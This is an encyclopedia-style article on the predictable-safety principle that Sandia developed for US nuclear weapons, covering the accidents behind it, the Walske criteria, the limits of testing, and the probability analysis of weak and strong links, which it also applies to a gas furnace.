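# Predictable safety in nuclear weapon design and as a standard for AI

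## The weapon accidents that led to the principle

Predictable safety is the engineering principle that a dangerous system must fail safe because of design properties that its designers have identified in advance and can analyse and test. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories developed it for United States nuclear weapons from 1968 onwards. For example, a weapon designed this way stays safe in a fire because one of its parts melts at a known temperature, not because earlier weapons happened to survive fires. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have since taken the principle as a model for their field.

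Three national laboratories design US nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia designs the electrical system that arms and fires it. Sandia also joins the parts into a complete weapon. This makes it responsible for the safety of the whole weapon, according to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012).

### Two kinds of explosion

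A modern nuclear weapon holds a core of fissile material, the pit, inside a shell of chemical high explosive. When the weapon is used as intended, electrical detonators set off the explosive at several places at once, and the blast compresses the core until a nuclear chain reaction starts. In an accident, the explosive may burn, or a blow may set it off at one point. Such a blast can kill people nearby and scatter plutonium as fine particles that cause cancer if inhaled. It should not produce a nuclear detonation, because an explosion that starts at one point compresses the core unevenly.

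Designers call a weapon one-point safe if, when its explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million. The standard wording of this requirement dates from April 1968 and appears in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by Bill Stevens, the engineer who led Sandia's first department for nuclear weapon safety. One-point safety offers no protection if an accident sends arming and firing signals through the weapon's own circuits, because the detonators would then work as they would in war. Sandia was responsible for keeping stray electrical energy away from the detonators.

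Engineers sort the conditions a weapon may face into two classes. In normal environments, which are the expected conditions of storage, transport and operation, the weapon must stay both safe and reliable. In abnormal environments, which are accident conditions such as fire, crushing, lightning or submersion, the weapon must stay safe but need not work. Designers can therefore let a part fail in a fire, as long as its failure leaves the weapon safe.

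### From separate capsules to sealed weapons

In the earliest weapons, crews stored the fissile material in a capsule apart from the bomb casing and inserted it only when preparing for a strike, usually in the bomb bay during flight. Until then, a crash or fire could not cause a nuclear detonation because the bomb had no fissile core. Stevens calls this control "absolute, not probabilistic", except against deliberate unauthorised human action. The accident record supports this. Wolfgang notes that in several accidents the high explosive went off while the capsule was elsewhere, and no radioactive material spread.

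This protection worked only while the fissile capsule was kept apart from the explosive. From 1952 some bombs carried a motor-driven screw that pushed the capsule into place, and an accident could in principle run the motor or force the capsule in. From 1957 the laboratories moved to sealed-pit weapons, which had the fissile material built into the explosive at the factory. These weapons needed less fissile material and less maintenance, and exposed workers to less radiation. They also made missile warheads practical, since nobody can insert a capsule into a warhead in flight.

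A sealed weapon was always complete, so its safety in a crash depended on its one-point safety and on switches in its electrical system. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), by a Sandia engineer, describes the early case for those switches as a set of assumptions without a technical basis. Designers assumed that soldered joints would open in a fire and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Later component tests at Sandia, under Stan Spray, showed that some short circuits could instead lead to further, more dangerous faults. Meanwhile, the Air Force was flying bombers with nuclear weapons on board around the clock so that an attack could not catch them on the ground. This practice, called airborne alert, gave sealed weapons many more chances to be in a crash.

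### Four accidents

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two hydrogen bombs separated from the aircraft as it broke up, somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. One came down by parachute with little damage. The other fell free and broke apart on impact, but neither bomb's high explosive went off. Part of the second bomb, containing uranium, is still in the ground because excavators could not reach it. Five of the eight crew members survived.

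The best-known claim about Goldsboro is that a single switch prevented a nuclear detonation. Parker F. Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, made this claim in a 1969 assessment that was later declassified (KVPR, 2013). Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb. According to Global News, he found that one had no effect in the air and that the break-up of the aircraft had defeated two more, which left what he called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch".

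Jones was writing eight years after the accident, but two Sandia reports from February 1961 support his conclusion, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records. The reports indicate that only a main control switch, set to "safe", prevented a nuclear detonation. Classification rules barred Stevens from discussing in his history what examiners found in the recovered parts.

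This evidence supports the claim that one barrier remained, but it does not show how close that barrier came to failing. The slides accompanying Donnell's paper list 25 cases between 1961 and 1981 in which switches of this general type, called ready/safe switches, operated inadvertently because of malfunction or human error. A failure rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many switches were in service, but these cases show that such switches could fail.

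Sandia's engineers drew a deeper lesson from the other three mechanisms. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft moves in much the same way as one that a crew releases on purpose, so a device that arms the weapon when it senses a drop will respond to both. According to Donnell, this recognition led to the later idea of a unique signal, a pattern that indicates human intent and that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Goldsboro also exposed a delay in making bombs safer. Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to such an accident, and the kit was available, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. After the crash, that type of bomb was taken off deployment until the work was complete.

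On 8 December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons was taxiing over ice during an exercise at Bunker Hill Air Force Base, Indiana, when the jet blast of the aircraft ahead helped push it off the taxiway. Its landing gear hit a concrete manhole box and the aircraft caught fire. Parts of all five weapons burned, though contamination stayed near the wreck. Engineers were struck that the bombs had gone from extreme cold to intense heat within moments, a sequence nobody had designed for. Wolfgang credits this accident with the shift from designing against a list of particular environments to designing safety in systematically. Donnell draws a stricter rule from this accident and Goldsboro, that designers should assume fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can arrive together, or one after another in the worst possible order.

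The accidents at Palomares and Thule caused a different harm, plutonium contamination. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven of the eleven men aboard the two aircraft. Three of the B-52's four bombs fell on land, and the high explosive in two of them detonated and spread plutonium over the countryside. US crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States, and a search team recovered the fourth bomb from the sea in April. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland, and the high explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. Crews spent four months removing about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water.

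Neither accident produced a nuclear yield, so one-point safety held six times in real crashes. Six cases are mildly reassuring but too few to establish a limit of one in a million. The accidents also showed that a one-point-safe weapon could still contaminate another country's territory. The government ended airborne alert after Thule, and the Defense Department set out to reduce the danger of dispersing radioactive material and to write quantitative limits on accidental detonation.

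### The Walske criteria

Before 1968, a typical requirement limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation from component failure to one in a million during storage, transport and handling. Stevens explains that this limit was ambiguous because it could apply to each weapon, each type of weapon or the whole stockpile, and to a year or a lifetime.

Stevens credits the worked example to Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the body through which the Defense Department dealt with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Suppose the limit applies to each weapon and the country has about 10,000 of them. For risks this small, the chance that at least one detonates is close to the sum of the separate chances:

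10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

A requirement that sounded extremely strict therefore allowed a one in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear detonation somewhere in the stockpile, a risk no official could have defended in public.

Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 required that the probability of a premature nuclear detonation in normal environments, before launch or release, not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime. In abnormal environments, the limit was one in a million per accident or exposure. Multiplied across the national stockpile, the first limit gives a risk of one in 100,000 from normal conditions. The total risk from accidents also depends on how many weapons are involved in them. Ending airborne alert reduced that number, while tightening the design reduced the probability of detonation in each accident.

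Wolfgang presents the criteria as a response to the accidents, which is broadly right. The Thule crash probably gave urgency to work that was already under way, since Stevens dates the discussions behind the criteria to 1967, before the crash, and Walske's letter followed it by less than eight weeks. Walske wrote that he understood the new limits would add nothing to development times or costs.

Setting a safety limit does not give engineers a way to meet it or to check that a weapon does. This became clear in July 1972, when the Army used a calculated probability to defend the safety of SAFEGUARD, its planned antiballistic missile system. Walske asked whether anyone could support the figure. Stevens answered that it might hold in normal environments, but that nobody could predict how the hardware would respond in an accident. The computer code behind the estimate came from reliability work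 and had never dealt with accidents. A special review then found that one electrical fault could set off launch functions in the system's Sprint missile. Engineers corrected the worst circuits. For the conditions they could not correct in time, a new rule kept the warhead disconnected until crews were about to lower the missile into its silo. This partly restored, for this one weapon, the older practice of keeping weapons safe by separating their parts.

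### The slow adoption

By 1972 Sandia had the main elements of Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), the architecture that combines isolation, incompatibility and inoperability to meet Walske's limits. Putting it into new weapons was easier than modifying or retiring the thousands of older ones the military already had. That campaign fell largely to Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973.

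Peurifoy reviewed the stockpile within months and concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft posed a high safety risk. He first met opposition inside his own laboratory, Sandia. When his staff briefed senior management in February 1974, some executives objected that a retrofit would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, went ahead. In November 1974 Fowler wrote to the government official in charge of weapon programmes, recommending that it retire or retrofit seven types of weapon over the next decade and replace four more. He urged that, until then, the older weapons stand on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

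Stevens writes that officials responded mostly by delaying action with further studies, though he praises the technical quality of the largest study. Sandia's engineers kept making their case with an exhibit of burned and crushed components, which they had shown to about 5,000 people by 1990.

The first bombs with ENDS, a new version of the B61, entered the stockpile in 1976, but having the hardware did not guarantee its protection. Some of these bombs were on alert in Europe under ageing F-4 fighters that lacked the equipment to send the unique signal in flight. The Air Force chose to bypass the switch that required the signal, which left the bombs without one of their two safety features against nuclear detonation.

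Older weapons changed even more slowly. A retrofit of the widely deployed Mark 28 bomb began in 1984 and stopped a year later for lack of money. Air Force officers argued that they had improved fire control at their bases and that replacements for the old weapons were coming. The record partly supported them, since 31 of the 32 accidents on the US list took place by 1968. But an old weapon was no safer in an accident just because accidents had become rarer. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles burned on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind kept the flames away from the missiles.

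The dispute eventually centered on one weapon, the SRAM-A short-range attack missile, whose warhead was already well into development when Walske wrote his letter. In 1988 a review panel under Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, judged that the potential for a nuclear weapon accident would remain "unacceptably high" until such issues were resolved. Little happened until April 1989, when Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise the matter with the Secretary of Energy. The directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned the next spring, and the *Washington Post* reported the story in May 1990.

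In June the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, ordered the missiles temporarily removed from alert bombers, and in July a joint study by the two departments found the missiles' nuclear safety inadequate. Congress had meanwhile appointed three physicists to examine nuclear weapon safety. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an extract from their findings, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) attribute the removal to concern about accidents that could scatter plutonium "or even generate a nuclear yield". Stevens considers their full report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the first broad account of the weapon safety process that was easily available to the public.

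Stevens took part in these events on Peurifoy's side and concedes that others may read them differently, but his history and the physicists' report describe the same outcome. Cheney made the removal permanent in December 1990, almost 23 years after Walske set the standard.

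## What "predictable" means and why testing cannot supply it

Sandia's engineers required a weapon's safety to be predictable so that they could show the weapon met Walske's limits. They used "predictable" in a stricter sense than usual.

### Sandia's definitions

Donnell defines "predictable" as "certain to happen based on knowledge and experience". The knowledge must concern attributes of the design that are identifiable, analysable, testable, controllable and verifiable. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) explains that the first three terms require engineers to be able to point to the parameter that keeps a part safe, analyse it with the techniques they have, and demonstrate it in a physical test. "Controllable" means that the factory can produce the part repeatably, and "verifiable" means that inspectors can show that its critical parameters meet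 their requirements.

For a part that stops working when it melts, the parameter is its melting temperature. Engineers can calculate when a given heat will melt the part, measure the melting temperature on samples, specify the same material for every unit, and check each batch.

Donnell uses "first principles of physics and chemistry" to mean inherent characteristics of materials, such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength, that give a predictable response to a specified stimulus. A Sandia engineer may simply measure a melting temperature, whereas physicists usually use "first principles" to mean a derivation from fundamental laws.

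Assured safety applies the same idea to the whole weapon. The design must keep energy that could cause a detonation away from the critical parts until the weapon has irreversibly lost the ability to work. Donnell adds that the design must be safe in any accident, including one the designers never considered. They can aim for this because a severe enough accident destroys the weapon's ability to detonate. If an essential part melts well before the barriers around it fail, the designers don't need to predict how hot the fire will become.

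The idea is older than these definitions. Sandia Laboratories' *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972) set the goal that safety-critical elements should respond to normal and abnormal environments "in a predictable manner". It noted that as the main parts of a weapon became more connected, more of the system affected safety. It proposed reversing this trend so that only a small enclosed portion had to behave predictably in an accident. Parts in that portion should fail through their own physical properties, preferably without help from any other device.

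Stevens traces the approach to 1969, when his new department was looking for a safety concept that did not depend on arguments about probability. He wanted engineers to put the safety hardware on a table, state how it would behave, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong. Until then, analysts had asked how a system would behave in a fire, whereas his staff asked whether it would behave as they had predicted.

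### Reliability, accident records and probability estimates

Reliability is the chance that a weapon works when its users want it to. It can conflict with safety because, as Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, every added safety device is another part that could fail and leave the weapon a dud. The Army objected for this reason in the late 1950s, when Sandia wanted an extra switch in missile warheads. Predictable safety concerns how parts fail, so a weapon that a fire has made useless can still meet the standard.

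A good accident record is weak evidence of safety if nobody understands why the accidents ended well. Weaver compares relying on such a record to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

A probability estimate can be just as weak. Stevens's staff had to review fault trees with claimed probabilities of one in ten billion or less. These diagrams trace how combinations of failures could lead to an accident. No accident data could have supported such figures, and he and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site agreed to leave probabilities out of their own safety analyses. A single test can refute an engineer who predicts a particular response for a particular reason, but it provides little evidence for or against a claim of one in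 ten billion.

The standard is also narrow. In 1972, Sandia Laboratories defined nuclear safety as preventing a significant nuclear yield except in intended use. A weapon can meet that definition and still scatter plutonium, as bombs did at Palomares and Thule. Donnell lists preventing dispersal and protecting against deliberate misuse as separate requirements.

These aims could conflict. Stevens considered a mechanism that would deliberately set off a weapon's high explosive in a severe accident, destroying the weapon but dispersing its plutonium. He asked a small task group what risk of dispersal the public might accept in return. The group concluded that the limit would have to be stricter than weapon designers could tolerate. Another Sandia project tried to protect the explosive inside a very strong, insulated case, but this would have made the bomb several inches wider and correspondingly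 heavier. Brewer's slides list both dispersal and detonation as unsafe states but give numerical limits only for detonation.

### What heat did to circuit boards

Between 1969 and 1972, Stan Spray's division and Sandia's materials specialists studied how common weapon materials behave under severe conditions. At first they hoped to write a handbook that would let designers calculate how each component would respond. For two years they tested bare samples, such as the plastic coating on copper wire, then moved to circuit boards encased in protective plastic.

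By early 1972, test results had undermined how engineers thought about burning electronics. Every encasing plastic they tested charred within some range of temperature and time, and the char conducted electricity. Stevens writes that short circuits between separate circuits were therefore "to be expected". A fire could create current paths that were not on the circuit diagram, which shows only the paths in an intact board.

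Other safeguards could fail in less obvious ways. The solder in a heat-sensitive fuse was supposed to melt and break the circuit, but it could flow back into place and reconnect the wires. Weaver adds that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, and that an impact could force switches closed.

One test showed how a short to ground could cause worse faults instead of a dud. Engineers passed a very high current through the ground circuit of an encased board from the warhead for Walleye, a guided bomb. Charring and splattered metal created conducting paths between circuits that should have stayed separate. The warhead had just completed development. Sandia's managers had production stopped and the first few units recalled, and engineers added fuses to prevent such currents. Decades later, Sandia was still teaching these lessons in a tutorial that its *Nuclear Weapon Safety*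 calls the "Burned Board" briefing.

One burned board that conducted was enough to refute the assumption that burned boards do not conduct, but no single test could have shown the assumption to be true.

### Why tests cannot establish safety

Donnell states that it is impossible to "test-in" safety. His argument starts with the variety of accidents, in which hazards can combine in any order. A weapon that stays safe in a fire may not stay safe in the same fire after a crash has bent its case.

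The number of possible accidents grows quickly as hazards combine. Sandia's 1972 report lists six abnormal conditions: fire, crushing, severe shock, lightning, flooding and fragments. If an accident can involve any number of them, one after another and each at most once, there are 1,956 possible sequences. With three levels of severity for each hazard, there are more than 730,000. These counts leave out simultaneous hazards, the direction of a blow and the time between events.

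Donnell calls destructive tests across the specified accident conditions prohibitively expensive and says the facilities to run them do not exist. A destructive test also destroys the unit being tested, so the result is useful only if the remaining units are the same in every way that affects safety. Sandia therefore controls changes to safety-critical features, checks materials and manufacturing processes, and keeps testing samples throughout a weapon's life.

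The required probabilities also lie far beyond what anyone could count. By the late 1960s, accidents had exposed 23 American nuclear weapons directly to fire without a nuclear detonation. Suppose, generously, that these were comparable and independent trials, each with the same probability *p* of a detonation. The chance of 23 clean results in a row is then (1 − *p*)²³. Statisticians set a 95% upper limit on *p* by finding the value at which so lucky a run would occur only 5% of the time:

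(1 − *p*)²³ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.12

The record is therefore compatible with a detonation risk of up to about 12% per fire. Even this limit applies only to fires and weapons like those in the record.

The same formula gives the number of clean trials, *n*, needed to show that the risk is no greater than one in a million:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3,000,000

That is about 300 times the stockpile of 10,000 weapons in Walske's example. Brewer makes the same point with a much easier target, just 50% confidence that one safety subsystem fails no more than once in a thousand times. Engineers would need about 700 tests without a failure to reach it, and those tests would cover only one set of conditions. Repeating them for each of the 1,956 sequences would take almost 1.4 million tests.

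A government could build more facilities and pay for more tests, so if cost were the only difficulty, the conclusion would depend on the budget. The number of trials required is a harder problem, and the variety of accidents makes it worse, because three million trials without a failure in one kind of fire would provide little evidence about a fire that follows a crash.

*A thematic approach to system safety*, a Sandia paper in the journal *Process Safety Progress*, claims that engineers who design for safety that can be predicted from material properties do not need to know how intense an accident might become, or to analyse and test a large array of scenarios. Both benefits depend on choosing a property that determines the outcome across those scenarios.

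### Three objections

The method still depends on testing, as Donnell's definition requires, because engineers learn material properties that way. But these tests examine materials rather than whole weapons. Measuring a melting temperature takes a small sample, and laboratories can repeat the measurement cheaply under controlled conditions. The result then applies to every part made of that material, whatever started the fire. Weaver describes a similar role for larger tests, which engineers use to calibrate and confirm computer models and to study accident conditions that the models cannot represent accurately. The argument therefore gives no reason to test less, though it does rule out testing as sufficient proof that the whole weapon is safe.

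A more serious problem is that a derivation can miss a failure path. The Walleye designers had sound reasons to trust their circuit diagram, but it did not show the dangerous path. Stevens's department learned how hard a complete search would be when it ran a computer analysis of a made-up electrical system, disguised as an electric stove to avoid secrecy rules. The system was no more complicated than early weapon circuits, yet the program produced far more potential failure paths than anyone could examine.

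Making safety depend on fewer parts of the weapon reduces this problem, because engineers have less to reason about, but it cannot guarantee that their reasoning is complete. Weaver concedes that engineers in the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe, and that future accidents or studies may reveal gaps in current understanding.

Sandia's other defence is independent assessment. According to Donnell, the designers alone must prove that a design is safe, while reviewers inside and outside their organisation challenge the proof aggressively, starting as early as possible. Brewer says the assessors have their own funding and managers, report directly to Sandia's executives, and may question any aspect of a weapon's safety throughout its life. Reviewers who depended on the design team for money or promotion would have reason to be lenient.

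Brewer dates this assessment department to 1968. Stevens recalls that none of the groups in his department had the job of assessing or certifying other people's designs, so the separation Brewer describes probably developed later. Spray's *History of US nuclear weapon safety assessment* traces an older check, the practice of requiring both civilian and military judgement, to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. None of these checks can prove that a design has no hidden failure path, but a second group with different assumptions has a better chance of finding one.

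No evidence can establish that an event is literally "certain to happen." The phrase is defensible as a conditional claim that a part will melt if it contains the specified material and reaches the specified temperature. It remains uncertain whether a particular part will meet those conditions in a particular accident, and Sandia's own numbers reflect that uncertainty.

Weaver explains how engineers justify a figure of one in a million without a million tests. They give the weapon two safety subsystems, each of which should fail no more than once in a thousand accidents, and multiply:

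1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This works only if the two failures are independent. Suppose the second subsystem has a one in ten chance of failing whenever the first fails, perhaps because the same fire damages both. The combined risk is then 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times Walske's limit. Weaver warns that true independence is harder to achieve in more complex systems. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, points out that the textbook definition of independence relies on observed data. Where data are scarce, engineers have to use physical differences between the subsystems to argue that they are independent.

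The figures being multiplied are also partly judgements. According to the 1972 report, engineers often put the failure probability of a single strong link, the switch that blocks energy from the critical parts, at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. They estimated it because collecting enough data to measure it would have been too difficult and costly. The final figure of one in a million is therefore a reasoned engineering judgement, and it deserves less trust than a measured failure rate of the same size.

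Sandia partly acknowledges this in its current practice. Brewer writes that safety requirements are "asserted" to be met, based on first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. Donnell admits that some aspects of every design "can never live up to the perfection implied by 'assured safety'". Reviewers report these shortfalls to the executives and government officials responsible for the weapon, and the statement that releases it to the military may include limitations and exceptions.

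## Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Nuclear weapon designers use three principles to build hardware that responds predictably. Donnell defines isolation as the predictable separation of weapon parts from energy that could operate them. Incompatibility is the use of energy or information that "will not be duplicated inadvertently", and inoperability is the predictable inability of weapon parts to function.

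Each principle depends on the others. A weapon behind a perfect barrier would be safe but useless, because nobody could detonate it. The barrier therefore needs an entrance for authorised energy that opens only for a signal that accidents do not produce. Every real barrier also fails in a severe enough fire or impact, so the weapon must lose its ability to detonate before the barrier fails. Inoperability cannot replace the barrier, because a weapon may still work after a mild accident.

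### Barriers, switches and signals

Brewer presents this reasoning as a sequence of design steps. Designers first make the weapon unresponsive to as many kinds of energy as they can. They then isolate whatever still responds to stray energy. Where the isolation would also block intended energy, they add a switch that lets it through only in response to the right signal. Finally, they add a part that will disable the weapon before any of these protections fails.

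The parts needed for a detonation sit inside an exclusion region, an enclosure that keeps out energy capable of setting them off. The switches in its wall are strong links, which stay locked until they receive a unique signal. At least one part inside is a weak link, which fails early and permanently in an accident and without which the weapon cannot detonate.

Donnell notes that some energy always leaks through a barrier. Designers therefore choose firing energy unlike anything the weapon is likely to encounter, so that a small leak does no harm. Wolfgang gives the example of 440-volt, three-phase power, which designers avoid because it is a common commercial supply, and a weapon that ran on it could respond to a fallen power line.

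The unique signal applies incompatibility to information, so its pattern must differ from what damaged equipment produces. Suppose a switch opened only after 20 correct two-way choices in a row. Random choices would open it about once in a million tries, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. That figure does not apply to accidents, because the signals they produce are not random. A short circuit tends to produce a steady voltage or a regular pulse, so a pattern of 20 identical choices would be a poor signal despite its length.

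Brewer warns against storing any part of the intent signal inside the weapon, because a fault could then send it without anyone intending to. Donnell's slides show two strong links, one that requires a signal of human intent and another that requires a signal tied to the weapon's trajectory. The trajectory signal alone would not have been enough protection at Goldsboro, where the bombs fell much as they would have after a deliberate release.

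### One fire, step by step

Donnell's slides illustrate the principles with the worst case, a fire that heats the weapon from one side. The weak link is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, and it fails at 300°F. The strong link fails at 1,100°F.

Below 300°F both links are intact. The weapon could still work if the right energy reached it, so its safety depends on the strong link keeping that energy out. At 300°F the weak link, a capacitor, fails and the weapon can no longer detonate. Between 300°F and 1,100°F the weapon has two protections, because the strong link still blocks energy from parts that no longer work. Above 1,100°F the strong link may let energy through, but the capacitor has already failed.

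The capacitor's failure must be permanent. If the capacitor recovered as the fire cooled, the weapon could become operable again with a damaged strong link, much as melted solder in Sandia's fuse tests could flow back and reconnect a circuit. The capacitor must also fail only at temperatures well above those of normal service, or hot weather could disable the weapon.

Wolfgang calls this sequence a "thermal race" and compares it to asking whether an ice cream bar or a steel combination lock will melt first. The designers care about the order in which the two parts fail.

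A weak link of this kind helps only in accidents that destroy it. Wolfgang describes a transport accident in which a fallen power line touches the weapon after damage has bypassed an ordinary safety switch. Nothing has heated the weak link, so the weapon could still work, and safety depends on the two strong links. If a fuel fire then breaks out, the strong links eventually become unreliable, and safety depends on the weak link having failed first. Donnell's definition reflects this limit by requiring a weak link to fail predictably only in "specific abnormal environments". The claim that a weapon is safe in any accident therefore holds only if no accident defeats the isolation while leaving every weak link intact.

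### The chance that the strong link fails first

Manufactured parts vary, so each link has a range of possible failure temperatures. In *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004) calculate the chance that the strong link fails before the weak link. A weapon whose strong link fails first has lost its guarantee of safety, but it will not necessarily detonate.

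For one link of each type, the probability is:

P = ∫ f_S(t) [1 − F_W(t)] dt

Here *t* is the time since the fire began. f_S(t) is the probability density of the strong link's failure time, so f_S(t) dt is the chance that it fails within a short interval around *t*. F_W(t) is the chance that the weak link has failed by time *t*, so 1 − F_W(t) is the chance that it is still working. The product of f_S(t) dt and 1 − F_W(t) is the chance that the strong link fails in that interval while the weak link still works, and the integral adds up these chances over the whole fire.

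The multiplication assumes that, for a given fire, the two failure times are independent, meaning that knowing when one link failed does not help predict when the other will fail. A manufacturing error that affected both links could make this assumption false. A hotter fire makes both links fail sooner, so analysts have to calculate P separately for each course a fire might take. The worked examples in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure* (Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry, 2013) repeat the calculation for 100 sets of uncertain inputs, producing a range of answers.

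The temperatures on Donnell's slide can serve as averages in an example with invented spreads. Suppose that failure temperatures follow normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 50°F for the weak link and 100°F for the strong link. Suppose also that the two links are always equally hot. The race in time then becomes a comparison of failure temperatures. On average the strong link's is 800°F higher, and the standard deviation of the difference is:

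√(50² + 100²) ≈ 112°F

The strong link fails first only if this difference falls below zero, which is more than seven standard deviations below its average. The probability of this is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, or 4 in 10 trillion.

That figure comes entirely from the far tails of two bell curves, where no one has data, so it can't be trusted as a measurement. If no part could stray more than five standard deviations from its average, every weak link would fail by 550°F, every strong link would last to at least 600°F, and the risk would be exactly zero. But if one weak link in a million contained the wrong material and outlasted the strong link, the risk would be about one in a million, more than two million times the calculated value. Helton and colleagues warn that the infinite tails of such distributions usually include physically impossible values, and report that they have seen these tails cause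 serious errors in analyses that supported important decisions.

Uneven heating does more damage to the result. Suppose everything starts at 70°F and the fire is on the strong link's side, so that the weak link warms more slowly. With the same invented spreads, the probability changes as follows:

| Weak link's heating rate, compared with the strong link's | Weak link's temperature when the strong link reaches 1,100°F | Chance that the strong link fails first |
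|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,100°F | 4 in 10 trillion |
| One half | 585°F | 3 in 100,000 |
| One quarter | 328°F | 31% |
| One fifth | 276°F | 67% |

The materials are the same in every row, and only the path of the heat differs. The order of failure therefore depends on the layout of the weapon as well as on the melting temperatures of the materials. For this reason, designers place the two links close together, so that a fire that heats one also heats the other.

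An example in the 2004 report shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The weak link fails somewhere between 200°C and 600°C and the strong link between 500°C and 1,000°C, with every temperature in each range equally likely. The strong link heats 5% faster than the weak link, and the probability that it fails first is 3.72%. If both heated at the same rate, the probability would be 2.5%.

Adding links can increase or reduce safety, depending on how they are connected. Helton and colleagues check their computer calculations against cases where all links have identical properties, so every order of failure is equally likely. With one weak link and one strong link, the probability that safety is lost must be one half. Adding a second strong link lowers it to one third if both strong links must fail before safety is lost, but raises it to two thirds if the failure of either is enough.

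Later work relaxes other simplifications. The 2004 calculation assumes that a link fails the instant it reaches its failure temperature. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure* (Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, 2022) allows for a delay between the condition that leads to failure and the failure. A delay in the weak link would reduce its lead over the strong link. *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/ Strong Link Systems* (Brooks, Darby and Helton) examines that lead directly, as a margin in time or temperature. It uses evidence theory, which can put upper and lower bounds on a probability when there is too little information for a single figure. A margin of several hundred degrees is probably more informative to a designer than a probability with twelve zeros after the decimal point.

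### Independent layers and common causes

Besides the two safety subsystems that together meet Walske's limit for accidents, Sandia usually gives a weapon a third, which adds protection in normal conditions. If each fails no more than once in a thousand times and the failures are independent, all three together meet his limit of one in a billion:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Wolfgang adds that a single subsystem with a failure rate of one in a million would be much harder and more expensive to build, and almost impossible to verify.

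In a common-cause failure, one event defeats several layers. Brewer's example is a lightning strike that shorts one part, melts another and drives a third into an unsafe position. Brewer calls the failure "common-mode" when the parts also fail in the same way. For example, if a maintenance worker follows a faulty procedure and leaves three identical valves open, the second and third valves add no protection.

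To support a claim of independence, Brewer looks for differences in function, time and location. Two subsystems might use different materials or types of energy, operate at different moments, or sit on opposite sides of a barrier. Brewer's 2018 slides add that separate teams can design them, since one team may repeat its own mistakes. As a check, Brewer also proposes imagining a change to the signal that unlocks one safety feature. If the other feature would have to change too, the two may share a weakness.

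This advice is in tension with the lesson of the thermal race. A weak link should be close to the strong link it backs up so that one fire heats both, but subsystems meant to fail independently benefit from distance, which helps keep a single event from disabling them all. A compact weapon has little room for either arrangement, so distance alone is unlikely to provide independence, and much of it has to come from differences in materials and operation.

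Ageing can be a common cause of failure across the stockpile. Darby points out in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation* (2011) that the accepted limits apply to individual weapons and assume that failures in different weapons are independent. If a material deteriorates in the same way in every weapon, many weapons could lose the same protection at about the same time.

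### Passive features

Donnell requires safety-critical features to be passive, to fail safe and to be verifiable. Brewer contrasts a car's air bag, which is active because something must trigger it, with a physical barrier, which is passive because it is already in its safe state. According to lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare, passive features are preferable because they rely on physical principles, whereas an active safeguard has to detect a hazard and correct it, and either step can fail. The notes add that passive features restrict the designer more and are not always feasible.

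Weak links fit Brewer's definition awkwardly because they protect the weapon by changing state. They are still passive in the sense that matters here, since the heat from the fire that creates the danger also melts the part, without any need for a sensor or power supply. Brewer also accepts active features if the physics behind them is sound in the relevant conditions, so the preference for passive features is not absolute.

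### A gas furnace

Sandia's engineers have also tried the principles outside weapons. *Deriving and applying generally applicable safety principles*, a Sandia conference paper, describes a search for further principles based on physical laws. The search found no new principles, only strategies that were mostly parts or combinations of the original three. *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems* (1998) applies the three principles to a gas furnace's control system and contrasts the result with conventional practice.

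A furnace, like a weapon, must release energy on command and at no other time. A spring that holds the gas valve shut could provide isolation. If any steady voltage could open the valve, a damaged wire touching a power supply would release gas. Incompatibility would therefore require a control signal that such a fault cannot produce. For inoperability, a part near the valve could melt in a fire and permanently shut off the gas before the heat damaged the valve.

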